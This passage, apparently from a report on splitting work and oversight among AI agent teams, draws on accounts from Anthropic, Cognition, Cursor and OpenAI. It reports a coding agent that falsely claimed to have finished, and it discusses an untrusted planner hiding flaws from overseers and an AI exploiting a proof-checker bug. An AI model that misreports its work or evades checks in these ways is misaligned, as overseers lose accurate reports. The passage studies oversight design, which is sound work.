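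Enforcing the roles through strict message formats also prevented between 8% and 17% of these runs from finishing, because an agent kept producing messages that the format did not allow. Fixed formats can help weak overseers communicate, but a developer needs a plan for when an overseer can't follow them.

### What makes coordination cheap

Agents can sometimes divide work that has to happen in sequence without losing performance. The million-step solution to the Towers of Hanoi was entirely sequential, and splitting it into single moves worked perfectly. Each call had the strategy and received the complete position in a short message, so it had everything it needed. The losses in Minecraft came when a team turned a job of a few steps into several jobs that had to share the same budget. Whether the work is sequential matters less than how much one agent has to learn from another and whether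 the agents know beforehand what that is.

In financial analysis and automated research, agents could work for a long time before anybody needed their results, and an orchestrator or Advisor had already decided who would do what. The programmers in CooperBench also had clear assignments, but the assignments did not cover the assumptions their code shared. Those assumptions came up during the work, when each agent could see only its own side. Checking a program against a detailed rubric is closer to the financial analysis and research tasks, while looking for a flaw that nobody has described is closer to the CooperBench tasks.

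Even a well-planned panel lacks an evaluator like the one that guided the automated research. A developer could partly compensate by planting known flaws in some programs, including flaws that depend on two distant parts of a program, and comparing how many a panel and a single overseer find with the same number of tokens. This comparison, which none of these experiments made, would directly measure the coordination cost of checking, but only for the kinds of flaw the developer thought to plant.

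## Reports from large agent systems in use

Several companies have published accounts of how their own teams of agents divide work. These accounts have fewer controls than the experiments in the last section, but they describe much larger teams and longer jobs.

### Dividing a search

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described how the research feature of its Claude assistant works. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents. Each subagent searches for one part of the answer and returns a summary of what it found. The lead agent then decides whether to run more searches. Once it has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

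On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by splitting up the list, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Much of the gain may come from extra computation. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic sees this as the main reason to use a team, since subagents with their own contexts can together use more tokens than one agent can. That is plausible for long searches, but the 90.2%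 figure doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of using more tokens.

In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) quotes the company on the early failures of its agent system. Agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for nonexistent sources, and distracted one another with updates. Anthropic reduced these problems mainly by rewriting the instructions to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Human testers also noticed that the agents consistently chose websites designed to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. Adding more subagents would not have solved this, because they all had the same preference.

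### Keeping the writing in one place

In the same month, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Its first principle, according to the notes in *Cognition / Devin*, is that agents should share the full record of their work, not just individual messages. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), co-founder Walden Yan compares a divided task to a game of telephone and gives the example of building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. If one agent draws the scenery and another draws the bird, each has to choose a style and a scale, and the results may clash even if both follow their instructions.

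The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that work that is mostly reading is easier to divide than work that is mostly writing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that Claude's research subagents do not change anything the others rely on. Programming agents, by contrast, may all change the same program. Anthropic itself said that most programming tasks had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel than research does, and that tasks with many dependencies were a poor fit for its system.

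This is fairly encouraging for dividing oversight, because overseers mostly read. But Yan's objection still applies when they have to interpret what they read. If two overseers understand "a faithful replication" differently, their verdicts can clash as the scenery and the bird did.

Ten months later, Cognition wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent system now works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. One example is a separate agent that reviews code. ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, 58% of them severe. According to the blog gu-log, the reviewer starts without the context built up by the agent that wrote the code.

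This is an exception to Cognition's original advice to share everything. An overseer can benefit from lacking some of the context, because a reviewer that has read the writer's reasoning may adopt the writer's mistaken assumptions. The figures do not show how many bugs the reviewer misses or how often it objects to sound code.

Anthropic has also become more specific about when to use several agents. According to gu-log's summary, a later guide from the company recommends them only when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, or when the parts need specialists.

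### From flat teams to planners

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes how the company behind the programming tool Cursor first used a team of agents that all had the same role. The agents claimed tasks through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. Removing the lock made the system more robust, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

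Cursor's next designs put one agent in charge. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) reports that this agent eventually had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the work was finished. It stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and said it had finished when it had not.

The final design uses recursive decomposition. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and assigns parts of it to subplanners, which can divide their parts further. Workers carry out the undivided tasks in their own copies of the program and do not communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the plan. A panel of judges with a fixed rubric could use similar reports to raise problems that no criterion covers.

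Two attempts at stricter quality control failed. An agent that checked and merged every change became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. When every change had to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor instead accepted a low, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests a final pass to fix them before release. This is reasonable for a program, where many errors show up when somebody compiles or runs it, but riskier for oversight, where nobody may ever discover that an overseer wrongly accepted a flaw.

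Cursor later compared an older version of its system with a newer one. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) reports that both versions had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, using the same models and time limit. The table shows the runs that used the model Grok 4.5.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Stopped after about two hours | Four hours |
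| Conflicts between agents' changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

In the new system, planners had to make sure no two branches of the tree decided the same question. They also recorded their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicting changes. The level of coordination costs, Becker and Murphy's λ, seems to depend a great deal on how a developer organises the team, even when the models stay the same. But Cursor made many changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The comparison also did not vary the size of the pieces.

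Strong planners made cheap workers more useful. The team that used GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. The team with Opus 4.8 as the planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as the workers cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Both teams eventually passed the full test suite. A panel of overseers could save money in the same way, but the strong planner might be a model that the developer does not yet trust. The planner could hide a flaw by leaving it out of every overseer's assignment.

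Lin also describes reviewers inside the system, some of which saw a worker's full record, some only its output, and some only the program. Cursor also tried different models as reviewers. No type of reviewer caught everything, but Lin found that reviewers given different information complemented one another, and suspects that they contributed a lot to the quality of the results. This suggests that giving overseers different information, like choosing models from different families, could make their errors less correlated, although Lin gives no figures for how much the variety of reviewers helped.

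### Sixteen agents and one kernel

A flat team, with no planner, did much better in an experiment at Anthropic. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it, so agents working on different tasks did not have to wait for one another. After nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000, the compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

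This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could choose a different failing one. But the kernel was a single large test, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Having 16 agents was no more useful than having one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and further tests could narrow it down. For example, if one file out of 1,024 causes the failure, halving the selection each time finds it in ten tests. This let different agents work on bugs in different files.

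GCC therefore made it possible to check one part of the kernel without all the others having to be right, as the clicks did for the burglar in Simon's example of the safe. But some pairs of files worked separately and failed together, and finding them took another technique. A developer with a trusted reference for each part of a program could divide oversight of the program in a similar way, but would also have to test combinations of parts.

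The two companies' accounts are good evidence about which problems recur. Agents duplicated work or overwrote one another's changes in both Cursor's and Carlini's projects, which used different models and different rules for claiming tasks. The accounts are weaker evidence about how often large teams succeed, since companies choose which projects to write about and often sell the models or tools involved. They also can't show whether the work needed to be divided among so many agents, because Carlini reports no run with four agents and the same budget, and Cursor did not grade a run in which one agent did the whole job.

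### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, the largest team so far, about 10,000 OpenAI agents, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Agents could message others in their own group. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The proof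 arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the proof cost "millions of dollars".

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote approximately 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or about 48,000 tokens per message. Unless the messages were very long, most of those tokens were the agents' own work rather than messages. Coordination could still have used a large number of tokens, because a message to a group may have thousands of readers, and OpenAI's figures include only the tokens that agents wrote, not those they read.

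This result shows that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem for days and produce a single correct answer, but not that the problem required so many. OpenAI did not report what 1,000 agents would have achieved in ten times as long, and the smaller team that solved the Euler problem worked on a different problem.

### Why a proof checker makes integration cheap

OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. A Lean proof usually consists of many smaller results, called lemmas, each with an exact statement. Anyone who uses a lemma needs to know only its statement, because Lean has already checked its proof.

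Suppose one agent proves that a quantity stays below some limit at every time *before* one second, and another agent assumes that this also holds *at* one second. A person reading hundreds of pages could easily miss the gap. Lean would reject the second agent's argument because the first agent's lemma does not cover that case. But in the earlier example of a program that trains and tests on the same data, each overseer could correctly report that its own part looked fine, and nothing would reveal the problem.

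A proof checker also keeps agents' mistakes from building up. Without one, even rare mistakes at the leaves usually ruin a large tree in which every leaf must be right. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker rejects a wrong proof and the agent tries again. If agents succeed on half of their attempts, proving 1,000 true lemmas takes about 2,000 attempts, and every accepted proof is correct. Failed attempts still take time and money, and a bad decomposition can waste a lot of work, because no number of attempts will prove a false lemma.

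OpenAI's agents found their proof before it was translated into Lean, so the checker did not coordinate the search. The translation and checking took another 17 hours. GPT-6 Astra did this work, although the model that found the proof was significantly more capable. This is an encouraging case of a weaker model helping to verify a stronger one's work. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) notes that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust either model.

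People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, raises this problem for large AI proofs in general, along with the possibility that an AI system might exploit a bug in Lean. The first problem is fairly easy to handle for Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI's collection of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, identifies its two main results with alternatives C and D of the official problem. Mathematicians can therefore compare a short statement with the official wording instead of reading the whole proof.

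The same method works for software if somebody can state exactly what a program should do. A proof about one part can then rely on proofs about the parts it uses, and the checker tests whether they match. Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs much more common, and would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

However, a proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. A program that provably never crashes can still give wrong answers. To rule those out, a developer has to write down what the right answers are. Nobody knows how to do that for many questions in AI oversight, such as whether any results from an experiment on one model apply to the next.
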